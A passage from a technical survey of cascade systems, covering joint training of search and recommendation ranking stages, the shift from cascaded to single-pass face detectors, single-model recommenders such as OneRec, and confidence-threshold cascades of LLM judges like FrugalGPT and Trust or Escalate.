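Suppose the second stage would give a 5 to the page with a first-stage score of 1.8. The page's smoothed final score is 0.60 × 1.8 + 0.40 × 5, or about 3.08. If the first-stage score rises to 1.9, the final score rises to 3.30, because the second stage's score then gets more weight. If the second stage would give the page −3 instead, the same rise in the first-stage score lowers the final score from −0.13 to −0.31. The first stage can therefore learn which pages the second stage will score well. After training, the cascade uses ordinary cutoffs.

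Backpropagation across the stages also needs a connection between them, which separate neural networks lack. *Improved Face Detection and Alignment using Cascade Deep Convolutional Network* (2017) describes the same obstacle in face detection. Its solution was to feed information from each small network into the next larger one, so that the last network's error could reach the first.

### Half the cost of a single model, but a weak comparison

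Gallagher and colleagues built their stages from decision trees and trained them to reduce ranking errors and feature computation together. For a page's final score, they tried its last score, the sum of its scores, and its highest score.

One data set, MSLR-WEB10K, has 10,000 queries from a retired version of Bing, with about 120 pages per query and 136 features. On it, the joint cascades had four stages, with cutoffs of 40, 20 and 10. The other data set, from Yahoo, has 519 features, and the joint cascades had three stages on it, with cutoffs of 10 and 5. The separately trained cascade in the table uses the 2017 method of Chen and colleagues. Costs in the table are averages per page.

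| Ranker | MSLR: NDCG@5 | MSLR: cost | Yahoo: NDCG@5 | Yahoo: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model, cost ignored | 0.471 | 3,382 | 0.742 | 16,517 |
| Single model, cost-aware | 0.464 | 3,238 | 0.721 | 4,793 |
| Joint cascade, last score | 0.465 | 1,728 | 0.728 | 4,751 |
| Joint cascade, sum of scores | 0.467 | 2,802 | 0.728 | 5,476 |
| Joint cascade, highest score | 0.460 | 1,873 | 0.723 | 3,961 |
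| Separately trained cascade | 0.262 | 2,951 | 0.685 | 4,951 |
| BM25 or a variant | 0.257 | 100 | 0.667 | 150 |

On MSLR-WEB10K, the best joint cascade needed 47% less computation than the cost-aware single model. It ranked the top five results about as well and did slightly better on the first result, with an NDCG@1 of 0.478 against 0.470.

Part of this saving comes from having stages. A single model has to compute its features for every page, so one that took computation into account could save only 4% compared with one that ignored it. Gallagher and colleagues also had to choose their own figures for how much computation each MSLR feature needs, because Microsoft had not published any.

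The separately trained cascade did barely better than BM25 on MSLR-WEB10K. This is weaker evidence for joint training than it looks, because the separate cascade also had three stages instead of four and chose its features with a linear model instead of with trees. It did much better on the Yahoo data, so something about its method probably suited the MSLR data badly, and separate training may not have been the main problem.

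Averages also hide many queries that got worse. On the Yahoo data, Gallagher and colleagues compared the best joint cascade and the cost-aware single model with the BM25 variant. They counted a win or loss when a model was the overall winner or loser on a query and differed from the BM25 variant by more than 10%. The joint cascade had 1,120 wins and 510 losses, and the single model had 921 wins and 542 losses. Joint training therefore neither caused nor solved this problem. Gallagher and colleagues warn that cost-aware models are prone to over-tuning.

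### An Amazon test found no clear advantage

Trimbach, Abdallaoui and Missault of Amazon compared separate and joint training on their two-stage neural ranker in *Cost efficiency trade offs for neural cascade rankers in web search*. The first network had 16 hidden units and used only the features that seemed most important, while the second had 256 and used all the features.

Joint training minimized the sum of the two networks' errors. It applied the real cutoff when producing a ranking but skipped it during backpropagation, passing the second network's error signal directly to the first. Separate training minimized each network's error on its own.

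Joint training had no clear advantage over separate training, which produced rankings of similar or sometimes slightly better quality and was often more stable and easier to tune. Trimbach and colleagues give no figures for this comparison, but they used separate training for most of their later experiments. They tried every combination of many feature counts and cutoffs on three data sets. For each data set, the table shows the combination with the largest saving they list. The full model is the larger network, run on every page.

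| Data set | Features in stage 1 | Pages passed on | Feature cost saved | NDCG@10 | NDCG@10 of full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo | 50 of 700 | 17 | 40% | 0.770 | 0.772 |
| MSLR-WEB30K | 30 of 136 | 12 | 16% | 0.650 | 0.654 |
| Istella-S | 30 of 220 | 30 | 58% | 0.701 | 0.703 |

Gallagher and colleagues' separately trained cascade did badly on a smaller version of MSLR-WEB30K. On MSLR-WEB30K itself, separately trained stages came within 0.004 of the full model, so separate training does not always fail on this kind of data.

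The 16% figure may be unreliable. The paper lists a saving of only 6% for a first stage with 10 features and a cutoff of 15, which should save more than the 30-feature stage. Those 10 features should be among the 30, so computing them should take less work, and keeping three more pages out of about 120 would add very little.

Trimbach and colleagues suggest three reasons why joint training didn't help, but did not test them:

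- **The data may be too simple for the stages to need to adapt to each other.** This is possible, but there is a plainer explanation. The separately trained cascades were already within 0.004 of the full model, which left joint training very little to improve.
- **The cutoff may limit what the first network can learn from the second.** This is the most convincing of the three. The second network never scores the pages that the first one drops, so its error cannot show that a dropped page was good. Both networks also learned from the same relevance grades with the same kind of penalty, so the second network's signal mostly repeated what the first could already learn. Gallagher and colleagues' smooth gate carries more information, because it reflects how close each page is to the cutoff.
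- **Separate training may let the first network specialize in recall and the second in precision.** Nothing in the training encouraged this. Both networks used a penalty that rewards putting the best pages first, whereas a first stage only needs to keep them above the cutoff.

### The chance of surviving every stage

Wang and colleagues, in *Learning Cascade Ranking as One Network*, trained the stages to maximize the chance that a wanted item survives the whole cascade. A smooth version of sorting turns each stage's scores into a probability that each item makes that stage's cutoff. Call these p₁ and p₂ for two stages. The product p₁p₂ is a lower bound on the chance of surviving both, and the penalty for each item is

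−ln(p₁p₂) for a wanted item

−ln(1 − p₁p₂) for an unwanted item

The second formula lets the stages specialize in rejecting different unwanted items. Suppose the second stage gives an unwanted item a 90% chance of passing. The penalty is only 0.05 if the first stage gives the item a 5% chance, but 1.66 if the first stage also gives it a 90% chance. Training can therefore focus the second stage on the unwanted items that the first tends to let through.

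The first formula does not connect the stages in this way. For a wanted item, −ln(p₁p₂) equals −ln p₁ − ln p₂, so a low p₁ does not make training raise p₂ more strongly.

Wang and colleagues also gave each stage its own penalty, which trained it to pick out wanted items from all the candidates, not just those that earlier stages had kept. They tested the method on logs from a short-video service. Each list had 40 items, of which 10 were wanted. The first stage kept 30 and the second kept 20.

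| Training method | Share of wanted items in the final 20 |
|---|---|
| Gallagher and colleagues' joint method | 81.3% |
| Each stage separately, standard penalty | 85.4% |
| Each stage separately, new penalty | 87.1% |
| Survival penalty only | 87.1% |
| Survival penalty and new penalty for each stage | 87.3% |

Here an older joint method did worse than ordinary separate training. Wang and colleagues had to adapt the method to different models, and they point out that it learns only from items that users were shown, so the result doesn't show that smooth gates do worse in general.

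The third row is more informative. The two stages shared no parameters, so without the survival penalty they trained separately. They still achieved almost nine-tenths of the improvement over standard separate training. Most of the gain came from a better objective for each stage and from training the second stage on a wider range of items.

The survival penalty seems to have mattered more in production. Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, tested three methods on its advertising system for 15 days. Joint training raised revenue by 4.1% compared with a strong method that trains every stage on items from all stages. The new penalty without the survival penalty raised it by 1.7%. Kuaishou adopted joint training in January 2025, but only for two of the system's four stages.

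### Results from deployed systems in 2026

The most careful comparison comes from ByteDance's online shopping business. *OneTrans-V2* (2026) describes a single neural network that performs all three stages of a recommendation cascade. The network processes a user's history once, and every stage uses the result. Each stage still has its own features and objective, and a real cutoff.

The ByteDance team compared this network with separately trained stages that had the same design, size and data. With joint training, the first stage ranked the right item first in 15.4% more searches than with separate training. The two ranking stages improved by only about 0.3% on a measure of how well they rank the items each user clicks. When the first stage could use the shared history but could not influence how the network learned to represent it, its gain fell to 7.6%. The ranking stages' gains also fell,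 to about 0.2%, so the first stage's influence on that representation had helped the later stages too.

In both versions, the middle stage also learned to copy the last stage's scores. Without this copying, the joint network's middle stage was 0.97% worse on the same measure, while its last stage hardly changed. Copying therefore helped the middle stage more than joint training did, and engineers can do it with separate models.

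Replacing the old cascade with the new network raised sales per user by 9.74% in a live test. The new network used 2.4 times as much computation per request and had other improvements, so joint training accounts for only part of the gain.

*CS3* (2026) reports another large gain from making an early stage more consistent with later ones. In an advertising system with more than 400 million daily users, a first improvement to the retrieval stage raised revenue by 1.7%. Adding a component that made retrieval more consistent with the later rankers brought the total increase to 7.9%.

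Joint training can also magnify a flaw in the objective. In *UniRec*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) jointly trained two stages of Kuaishou's video recommender on objectives that included watch time. Long videos collect more watch time whether or not people prefer them, and both stages learned to favor them. Recommendations of videos of five minutes or more rose by 25%. Adding a penalty that compared videos only with others of similar length cut the rise to 3.2%. If separately trained stages have different objectives, one stage may limit another's bias, a protection that is lost when they share an objective.

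### When joint training pays

Joint training is most likely to be worthwhile when one team controls every stage, has examples of the items each stage drops, and serves enough people for a 1% gain to matter. The companies that have reported gains from joint training meet all three conditions. Joint training is less useful when the cascade already performs almost as well as its best model would if run on every item, or when different teams often replace their stages.

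Before training the stages together, engineers can train each stage on the items it will actually receive, give early stages an objective that rewards keeping good items, and train them to reproduce the later stages' ranking. In the Kuaishou and ByteDance experiments, steps like these produced much of the improvement without connecting the stages during training.

### Closed models and people

A developer cannot backpropagate through a person or an AI model available only as a paid service. But much of a cascade's behavior depends on settings outside the models, and the developer can still adjust those together.

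Kong and colleagues trained only the small networks that score videos at each stage by combining predictions of whether a user will click on, like or finish them. They left the models that make these predictions unchanged. In a nine-week test, total watch time rose by 0.675% and the number of active users by 0.189%.

They also found that two stages may need different settings to agree. They fixed the later stage's formula, which weighted three predictions by 1.5, 2 and 3, then tried many weights for the earlier stage. Copying the later stage's weights did not give the closest agreement, because the earlier stage made predictions of different quality and handled different items. Two AI judges may likewise need different thresholds or instructions to apply the same standard.

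Thresholds are the easiest setting to adjust. Suppose a developer wants to screen 100,000 outputs and keep 95% of the violations. A second judgment costs 50 units and a human review costs 2,000. The table compares two invented pairs of thresholds, each of which keeps about 95% of the violations (0.99 × 0.96).

| First judge | Second judge | Outputs sent to second judge | Outputs sent to people | Cost after the first judge |
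|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose, keeps 99% | Strict, keeps 96% | 30,000 | 600 | 2.7 million |
| Strict, keeps 96% | Loose, keeps 99% | 10,000 | 1,500 | 3.5 million |

When both judges' thresholds are tuned together, the loose threshold for the first judge is cheaper, because it allows a stricter second judge and therefore fewer human reviews. A developer who tuned the first judge alone might choose the strict threshold instead, because it passes on a third as many outputs.

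The order of the stages is another setting. In a rejection cascade with fixed thresholds, an item must pass every test, so the order affects the amount of computation but not the result. Suppose test A takes 1 unit of computation and rejects half of all items, while test B takes 3 units and rejects 90%. Running A first takes an average of 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5 units per item, and running B first takes 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.1. In a deferral cascade, the order also affects the verdicts, because the first confident judge decides.

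For a closed AI judge, prompting can partly replace training. The developer can collect the first judge's false alarms and put typical examples, with explanations, into the second judge's instructions. Human reviewers can study the same examples. This is roughly equivalent to Gao and colleagues' remedy, and the developer should test it on outputs that the first judge actually forwards.

A developer can also train a small separate model to decide which items to forward. *Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence* (2025) trains one to find items that the cascade's small model gets wrong and its large model gets right. Forwarding an item that both get wrong wastes money, and forwarding one that only the small model gets right adds an error. The paper's version uses signals from inside the models, which a closed service may not provide. A simpler version could use the small judge's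 verdict, its stated confidence and the length of the answer as inputs, and train on labeled items that both judges have graded.

All these settings depend on the models in the cascade. When a vendor updates a closed judge, the new version may be more accurate on average but still make the cascade worse, as in the cases Wu and colleagues found. The developer therefore has to test the whole cascade again and may need to reset its thresholds.

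## Why did single networks replace cascades in face detection, and is search following?

By the late 2010s, the best face detectors had replaced the series of tests on each window with one neural network that ran over the whole picture and scored every possible face position at once. These detectors found far more small and turned faces, and they suited graphics processors (GPUs), which do the same arithmetic on many numbers in parallel. Some recommendation systems have made a similar change since 2025. Web search still works in stages, mainly because documents don't overlap as windows in a picture do.

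### Cascades of neural networks

A convolutional neural network learns small filters from examples and applies them at every position in a picture. These filters separate faces from backgrounds much better than rectangle features do, but they take far more computation, so engineers first used the networks as the stages of a cascade.

*A Convolutional Neural Network Cascade for Face Detection* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2015) used three networks, for windows shrunk to 12, 24 and 48 pixels square. After each one, another network adjusts the surviving windows to fit the faces better, choosing from 45 combinations of size and position. The table gives averages for a standard set of 2,845 pictures.

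| Point in the cascade | Windows left per picture | Faces still covered |
|---|---|---|
| Before any network | 5,342 | 95.9% |
| After the 12-pixel network and adjustment | 389 | 94.8% |
| After the 24-pixel network and adjustment | 54 | 89.0% |
| After the 48-pixel network, merging and adjustment | 3.6 | 85.1% |

The first two networks lost 6.9% of all the faces, and the last lost another 3.9%. The last network might have rejected some of the faces lost earlier anyway.

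A version of the cascade with stricter thresholds took 71 milliseconds on one processor core to search a 640 × 480 pixel picture only for faces about 80 pixels wide. Running the 48-pixel network on every window took 770 milliseconds.

*Joint Face Detection and Alignment using Multi-task Cascaded Convolutional Networks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) refined this design into a widely used detector called MTCNN. It also has three networks, but each one scores a window and corrects its position. The last also marks the eyes, nose and corners of the mouth. In a speed test, 300 runs of the first network took 0.031 seconds and 300 runs of the last took 1.347 seconds, about 43 times as long.

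Like Viola and Jones, Zhang and colleagues trained later stages on windows that earlier stages let through. Within each batch, they also used only the 70% of examples with the largest errors.

### One pass over the whole picture

*FaceBoxes* (2017) lists three faults of these neural cascades. They slow down when a picture contains many faces, and training their parts separately gives a worse detector overall. They were also too slow for live video, processing about 14 pictures a second on an ordinary processor (CPU). The paper's detector scores 8,525 boxes in a single pass.

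*RetinaFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2019) took the same approach with a much larger network. The network turns a 640 × 640 pixel picture into five grids of features, ranging from 160 × 160 positions to 10 × 10. At every position it scores three boxes of different sizes, or 102,300 boxes in total. The finer grids handle smaller faces. The network also feeds information from the coarse grids into the fine ones, so the score of a tiny face can depend on its surroundings, such as a neck and shoulders.

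The next table gives the reported speeds in pictures per second. Zhang and colleagues don't give a picture size for MTCNN. The other speeds are for pictures of 640 × 480 pixels.

| Detector | CPU | GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues' cascade, 2015 | 14 | 100 |
| MTCNN, 2016 | 16 | 99 |
| FaceBoxes, 2017 | 20 | 125 |
| RetinaFace, small version, 2019 | 60 | about 710 |
| RetinaFace, large version, 2019 | not reported | 13 |

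Newer hardware and software account for part of this gain. In *EResFD*, Jeong, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran the small RetinaFace on the same CPU model that *FaceBoxes* used. It took 58.5 milliseconds per picture, or about 17 pictures a second, which is hardly faster than MTCNN's reported speed. So on CPUs, single-pass detectors mainly offered better accuracy at a similar speed.

### Small, hidden and turned faces

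*WIDER FACE* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2016) introduced a much harder test than the older collections, with 393,703 faces in 32,203 pictures. Half the faces are only 10 to 50 pixels high. The usual measure is average precision, which ranks all detections by the detector's confidence and rewards finding more faces with fewer false alarms.

Viola and Jones's detector scored 47.4% on faces over 300 pixels high and 4.0% on those of 10 to 50 pixels. It scored 38.0% on faces in typical poses and 5.3% on strongly tilted or turned ones. It scored 5.5% on faces that were more than 30% hidden.

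The table shows average precision on the validation set's three difficulty levels, except that the Viola–Jones scores come from the test set. *State of the Art of Quality Assessment of Facial Images* (2022) collects the figures for Viola–Jones, MTCNN and the large RetinaFace, and Jeong and colleagues report the other two.

| Detector | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viola–Jones | 41.2% | 33.3% | 13.7% |
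| MTCNN | 84.8% | 82.5% | 59.8% |
| FaceBoxes | 88.5% | 86.2% | 77.3% |
| RetinaFace, small version | 88.7% | 87.1% | 81.0% |
| RetinaFace, large version | 96.9% | 96.1% | 91.8% |

Viola and Jones's detector had not been trained on these pictures, but this probably explains little of the gap. When Yang and colleagues retrained two other older detectors on them, their scores on hard faces rose by only about 4 points.

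The large RetinaFace also can't reach 91.8% at 13 pictures a second, because Deng and colleagues got that score by running the network on several enlarged, reduced and mirrored copies of each picture. In *Sample and Computation Redistribution for Efficient Face Detection* (2021), Guo, Deng and colleagues ran a mid-sized RetinaFace once per picture at 640 × 480 pixels, and it scored 64.2% on hard faces. At that size, 79% of the faces in the hard set are less than 32 pixels across. Guo and colleagues' own single-pass detector scored 85.3% under the same conditions, in 11.7 milliseconds on a GPU.

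Better detection of turned faces also helps the systems that use the detector. Deng and colleagues replaced MTCNN with RetinaFace in a face recognition system without changing the recognition network's design. The system's accuracy at matching frontal pictures of people with profile views rose from 98.37% to 99.49%, which means it made about two-thirds fewer errors.

### Why one network won

Single networks replaced cascades in face detection mainly because neighboring windows share most of their pixels. RetinaFace's 102,300 boxes cover about 167 million pixels in total, roughly 400 times as many as the picture contains. A detector that cropped and processed each box separately would repeat most of its work hundreds of times. A convolutional network computes features once for the whole picture, and every box uses them.

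Viola and Jones's integral image was an early form of this sharing, but each window still needed its own features and votes. A single-pass network shares nearly all its work across boxes, so scoring one more box takes very little computation and rejecting one early saves almost no computation.

GPUs strengthened this advantage. Nvidia's GPUs run calculations in groups of 32 that carry out the same instruction together. Suppose each window in a group has an independent 5% chance of passing the first stage. The group must run the second stage if at least one window passes, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.95³², or 81%. Only 5% of the windows need the second stage, so most of each group running it sits idle.

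A cascade can avoid this by collecting the survivors into full groups before each stage, which is practical with three large stages but not with hundreds of tiny ones. *Acceleration and energy consumption optimization in cascading classifiers for face detection* (2024) describes a similar conflict on multicore processors. Early rejection reduces the work but makes each stage wait for the one before. Delaying all rejections until the end lets the cores work in parallel but adds a lot of computation.

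On a GPU, doing less arithmetic may also save little time. One version of Guo and colleagues' detector does five times as many operations per picture as another, but takes only 4.2 milliseconds, compared with 3.6 for the other.

A single network also avoids losing unusual faces to a crude first stage, such as MTCNN's, which judges each window from only 12 × 12 pixels. But removing the stages is not enough to find hard faces. Jeong and colleagues tested a small single-pass network whose grids did not share information, and it scored 61.2% on the hard set, about the same as MTCNN. When the grids shared information, the score rose to 77.7%. The gain came from features that combine fine detail with context, and a cascade loses that context when it crops each window.

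The new detectors still use some of the cascade's methods. More than 99% of RetinaFace's boxes contain no face, so Deng and colleagues trained it on the non-faces with the largest errors, about three for every face. Designers also still have to divide a limited amount of computation, now among layers instead of stages. Guo and colleagues compared 320 random designs with the same total computation and found that the best ones did about 80% of the main network's computation in its early layers, where the detector finds small faces.

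### Where small and staged detectors remain

Viola and Jones's detector is still easy to get and run. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) shows how to load OpenCV's pretrained version and runs it on a photograph of the Apollo 11 crew. The detector finds all three astronauts but also marks a false face in the fabric of Buzz Aldrin's sleeve.

Cascades also suit devices with little power, where most pictures or windows contain nothing of interest. *Exploring Computation-Communication Tradeoffs in Camera Systems* (2017) uses the Viola–Jones detector inside a camera as a filter before further processing. The 2024 paper on parallel processing runs cascades on low-cost ARM chips, the kind found in phones and small computers.

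But small single-pass networks now compete for this work. Feng and colleagues describe one that processes 105 pictures of 320 × 240 pixels a second on a 1.5 GHz ARM processor. It scores 77.0% on easy faces but only 39.5% on hard ones. MTCNN is more accurate on both, so a small single-pass network is not always better.

### Recommendations from one model

OneRec, a recommender from the video company Kuaishou, replaces retrieval and ranking with a single generative model. According to *OneRec* (2025), the first paper on the system, earlier generative models served only as a first stage because they were less accurate than a good series of rankers.

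Such a model generates recommendations much as a chatbot generates words. Each video has an identifier made of a few codes, and similar videos tend to share codes. The model takes in the user's history and outputs the codes of videos to show next. Three codes with 1,000 possible values each give a billion possible identifiers, but the model picks one by choosing among 1,000 values three times.

The model still discards candidates along the way, usually through beam search, which keeps only the most probable partial identifiers after each code. If a good video's first code has a low probability, the video drops out and later codes cannot bring it back. Unlike the stages of an ordinary pipeline, all these choices come from one model with one training objective.

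*A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) reports that OneRec raised total watch time by 1.68%. According to the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), OneRec's operating cost is 10.6% of a traditional pipeline's.

OneRec, a large model, costs less than the old pipeline, a cascade designed to save computation, partly because it makes better use of its hardware. It uses 28.8% of the hardware's computing capacity, while the old pipeline used only 11%. For the same number of operations, that difference alone would cut the hardware needed to 38% of what the old pipeline required. OneRec also avoids storing and transferring data between stages. *Quantized Inference for OneRec-V2* (2026) attributes the better use of hardware to dense, uniform computation, the kind that also favored single-pass face detectors.

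Other companies and services have followed. *Gryphon-v2* (2026), which also replaces a cascade with one model, describes several such systems. OneRec-V2 learns from users' actual responses, while OxygenREC learns partly from a ranking model's scores, which moves the ranker's work from every user request to training. The *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) cites related models for Kuaishou's online shopping (OneMall) and live streaming (OneLive).

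Staged recommenders have not disappeared. In 2026, Kuaishou still had a staged video recommender, and ByteDance's OneTrans-V2 kept its stages inside a single network.

### Why web search keeps its stages

A search engine cannot share computation among web pages as a face detector does among image windows, because the pages don't overlap. The most accurate rerankers also cannot do their work before the query arrives, because they process the query together with each page. In Peng and colleagues' tests, the smallest language-model reranker needed 9 trillion operations to score 100 passages. At that rate, scoring all 8.8 million passages in Nogueira and colleagues' collection would take about 800,000 trillion operations per query.

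A search engine can avoid scoring every page by generating page identifiers directly. *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models* (2026) describes several search models that do this from a query, whereas a recommender uses a person's history.

This is probably harder for the web than for a video service. If a recommender generates the identifier of a similar video by mistake, the user may like that video just as well, but a page similar to their bank's login page is useless to someone who wants to log in. Web pages also change constantly. An engine can add a new page to its index without retraining anything, but a generative model has to learn to connect the page's identifier with the queries it answers. Many pages get so few visits that there is little data for learning this.

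Recent research on search still uses stages. A good earlier stage can be more useful when the final model is stronger, because the stronger model takes longer to run. For example, at high reasoning effort, Sharifymoghaddam and Lin's search agent finished sooner with a reranker than without one.

### When does a cascade pay?

Suppose a cheap test costs c₁ per item, a strong test costs c₂, and the cheap test passes on a share p of the items. The cascade costs less than running the strong test on everything if

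c₁ + p × c₂ < c₂

or, equivalently, if c₁ < (1 − p) × c₂. The cheap test has to cost less than the strong tests it saves.

The table shows what happens when the strong test takes less compute while the first test still takes 1 unit and sends 10% of items on to the strong test.

| Price of the strong test | Strong test on everything | Cascade | Saving per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 11 | 89 |
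| 10 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.1 | −0.1 |

The two designs use the same amount of computation when the strong test takes 1 / 0.9, or about 1.11 units. If the strong test takes less than that, the cascade uses more computation and can still reject items that the strong test would have kept.

Single networks replaced cascades in face detection once a full scan became fast. Li and colleagues' cascade took 71 milliseconds, compared with 770 for a full scan. The small version of RetinaFace later scanned the whole image for faces of many sizes in 58.5 milliseconds, though on a somewhat faster CPU, so adding a first stage could save little time.

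The condition is simplest when the strong test takes the same time for every item. *Real-Time Pedestrian Detection With Deep Network Cascades* (Angelova, Krizhevsky and colleagues, 2015) describes a detector that runs a soft cascade first, then a tiny neural network, then a large one. The two networks alone took about 500 milliseconds per picture. The soft cascade took 7 milliseconds and passed on about 1,400 of some 100,000 windows, or 1.4%. But the networks still took about 60 milliseconds on these, 12% of their original time, because these windows were harder and a larger share of them needed the large network. A designer should therefore measure how long the later stages take on the items that actually reach them.

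The condition depends on the strong test's price relative to the cheap test's. If both prices in the table's first row fell to a tenth, the cascade would still cost 11% as much as running the strong test on everything. But the saving would shrink from 89 units per item to 8.9, so any fixed cost of building and checking the cascade would be harder to justify.

Lost items can make a cascade not worth using even when it still saves computation. Suppose 1,000 of a million items are wanted. The first test takes 1 unit of computation per item and passes 100,000 items, but loses 2% of the wanted ones, or 20. If the stronger test takes 100 units per item, the cascade saves 89 million units compared with running the stronger test on everything, or about 4.5 million for each lost item. If the stronger test takes only 2 units, the cascade saves 40,000 for each lost item. A designer might accept losing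 20 items for the larger saving but not for the smaller one.

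## How do today's judge cascades work, and what do they share with the older systems?

GPT-6 Astra costs about 277 times as much per judgment as JEV, so a cascade of the two saves money if JEV settles more than one item in 277. Price is therefore rarely the obstacle, but it is harder to know whether JEV's verdicts on the items it settles are as good as Astra's would have been.

Most judge cascades accept the cheap judge's verdict if its confidence reaches a threshold, and send the other items to a fallback judge or a person.

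*Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026) gives a formula for the result:

cascade accuracy = A + e × (b₂ − b₁)

Here A is the cheap judge's accuracy on all items, and e is the share of items it sends to the fallback judge. On those items, b₁ is the cheap judge's accuracy and b₂ is the fallback judge's.

Li and colleagues tried a threshold of 0.9 on 4,850 items from three public benchmarks. JEV alone was right on about 88.5% of them. It passed 23% of the items to Astra, which scored 75.0% on them, compared with JEV's 67.7%. This raised the cascade's accuracy to about 90.2% (88.5 + 0.23 × 7.3), while Astra alone scored 90.0%. A cascade can beat its fallback only if the first judge is more accurate than the fallback on the items it keeps. JEV was slightly more accurate on those items, with 94.7% against Astra's 94.4%.

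### FrugalGPT: the first cascade of commercial language models

In *FrugalGPT* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou applied this pattern to language models that answer questions. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) calls FrugalGPT the original cascade for commercial language-model services. *FrugalGPT* cites Viola and Jones's 2004 paper and Wang, Lin and Metzler's ranking cascade as earlier examples.

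FrugalGPT estimates confidence with a separate small model, trained on examples to predict whether an answer to a question is correct. An optimizer then chooses which language models to use, their order and their thresholds to maximize accuracy within an average budget.

In one test, models had to decide from a news headline which way the price of gold was moving. The optimizer put a small model, GPT-J, first. The cascade accepted GPT-J's answer if it scored above 0.96. Otherwise it tried a second inexpensive model, J1-Large, and accepted that answer if it scored above 0.37. GPT-4 answered the rest. The cascade cost 80% less than using GPT-4 for every headline and was 1.5 points more accurate, because the cheap models were sometimes right where GPT-4 was wrong.

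The paper's best-known figure, a saving of up to 98%, is for matching the accuracy of the best single model, not for improving on it.

A judge cascade can be simpler than FrugalGPT because it can work without training a second model to estimate confidence. A judge chooses from a few permitted verdicts, so the probability it assigns to its chosen verdict can serve as the confidence, as long as that probability is reliable.

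### Trust or Escalate: asking several simulated people

Jung and colleagues found that a judge model's confidence is often unreliable. On one set of chatbot answers, GPT-4 agreed with the majority of human raters on 72% of pairs, but its confidence differed from its actual rate of agreement by an average of 22 percentage points and was usually too high. Asking GPT-4 to state its confidence in words and numbers worked no better.

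Their alternative is to simulate several annotators. The judge sees five examples of one person's past choices and predicts which of two new answers that person would prefer. It does this again with examples from four other people. The cascade averages the five predictions, so disagreement among the simulated annotators lowers the confidence. If the probabilities for answer A are 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.60 and 0.40, the verdict is A with a confidence of 0.74.

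This cut GPT-4's average gap from 22 points to 9.5. Most of the improvement seems to come from asking several times with different examples, not from imitating real people. When Jung and colleagues kept the examples but assigned the choices at random, the gap was still only 11 points.

### Choosing a threshold that guarantees agreement

The user of Trust or Escalate first decides how often the cascade's verdicts should agree with people, for example 90% of the time. The method then needs a few hundred pairs that people have already labeled. It starts with a very strict threshold, such as 0.999, and lowers it step by step, checking the labeled pairs that pass.

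At each step it calculates an upper bound on the true rate of disagreement, to allow for luck in a small sample. Suppose that at a threshold of 0.95, 100 labeled pairs pass and the judge disagrees with people on 5. A true rate as high as 9.1% would produce 5 or fewer disagreements a tenth of the time, so 9.1% is the upper bound at 90% confidence. This is below the permitted 10%, so the search continues. At 0.90, 150 pairs pass and the judge disagrees on 11. The measured rate is 7.3%, but the upper bound is about 11%, so the search stops and the threshold stays at 0.95.

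For a cascade, the method sets the first judge's threshold in this way, removes the labeled pairs the first judge would settle, and sets the second judge's threshold on the rest. Viola and Jones likewise trained and adjusted each stage on the windows that reached it. With three judges, each gets a third of the permitted chance of failure, so the chance that at least one exceeds its limit stays within the total.

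Jung and colleagues tested a cascade of three models that are now old, Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They used 1,000 random splits of each data set into labeled and test pairs, and allowed a 10% chance of missing the target. The last column shows the results for GPT-4 alone, with its threshold chosen from the measured rate, without the upper bound.

| Data | Target agreement | Pairs given a verdict | Share of verdicts from GPT-4 | Trials that met the target | Trials that met it without the bound |
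|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 90% | 55.7% | 43.5% | 90.8% | 47.5% |
| Chatbot answers (Chatbot Arena) | 85% | 63.2% | 17.5% | 91.0% | 54.4% |
| Mixed tasks (Auto-J) | 80% | 42.6% | 28.9% | 90.2% | 56.5% |

The bound worked as intended. A threshold that barely meets the target on the labeled pairs will miss it on new pairs about half the time.

Simulating five people means running each judge five times, and on the Chatbot Arena pairs the cascade cost 2.8 times as much as running GPT-4 once per pair. With one simulated person, the cascade cost 34% less than GPT-4 and still gave a verdict on 60.9% of pairs, so the extra simulations added little on this dataset.

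### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee requires the labeled pairs to be a random sample of the pairs the cascade will judge. Developers often have labels for the outputs of older AI models but want to judge those of a new one. Jung and colleagues tested this by labeling pairs from one group of models and running the cascade on pairs from another. The cascade still met an 85% target in 91% of trials, but gave a verdict on only 55% of pairs instead of 63%. This is encouraging, although all the models were answering the same kind of question.

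The method also assumes that the judge disagrees with people less often as its confidence rises. Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, found that this was not always true of GPT-4, even with simulated annotators. If the most confident verdicts include many that people disagree with, the search can fail at its first step, and the judge is then not allowed to decide any cases. To address this, they train a small network to rank agreements above disagreements, using the judge's probabilities under many different sets of examples.

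Even when both assumptions hold, the guarantee applies only to the average over the pairs that get a verdict. A cascade that agrees with people on 90% of those pairs could still disagree with them on most pairs about law, if few of the pairs involve law.

The guarantee doesn't cover pairs on which every judge is unsure. Human raters found these harder too: on average, 82% chose the majority answer, compared with 90% for the pairs that the cascade judged. If a single person decided the unsettled pairs, other people would therefore not always agree with the verdict.

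Later methods offer related guarantees. *SCOPE* (2026) limits the error rate among the comparisons a judge accepts. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) adds a web search for factual questions when the judge's confidence is low. The judge then tries again, and if its confidence is still low, it flags the item for a person.

### JEV-as-a-Judge: keeping a strong judge's accuracy

Li and colleagues instead aimed for a cascade of JEV and GPT-6 Astra that was about as accurate as Astra alone, whatever that accuracy was.

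JEV judges each pair of answers twice, once in each order, and the cascade averages the two probabilities. If JEV gives answer A a probability of 0.97 when A comes first and 0.91 when it comes second, the confidence is 0.94. Averaging made little difference. Reversing the order changed JEV's verdict on 95 of 1,850 pairs, but its original confidence was 0.9 or more on only three of those.

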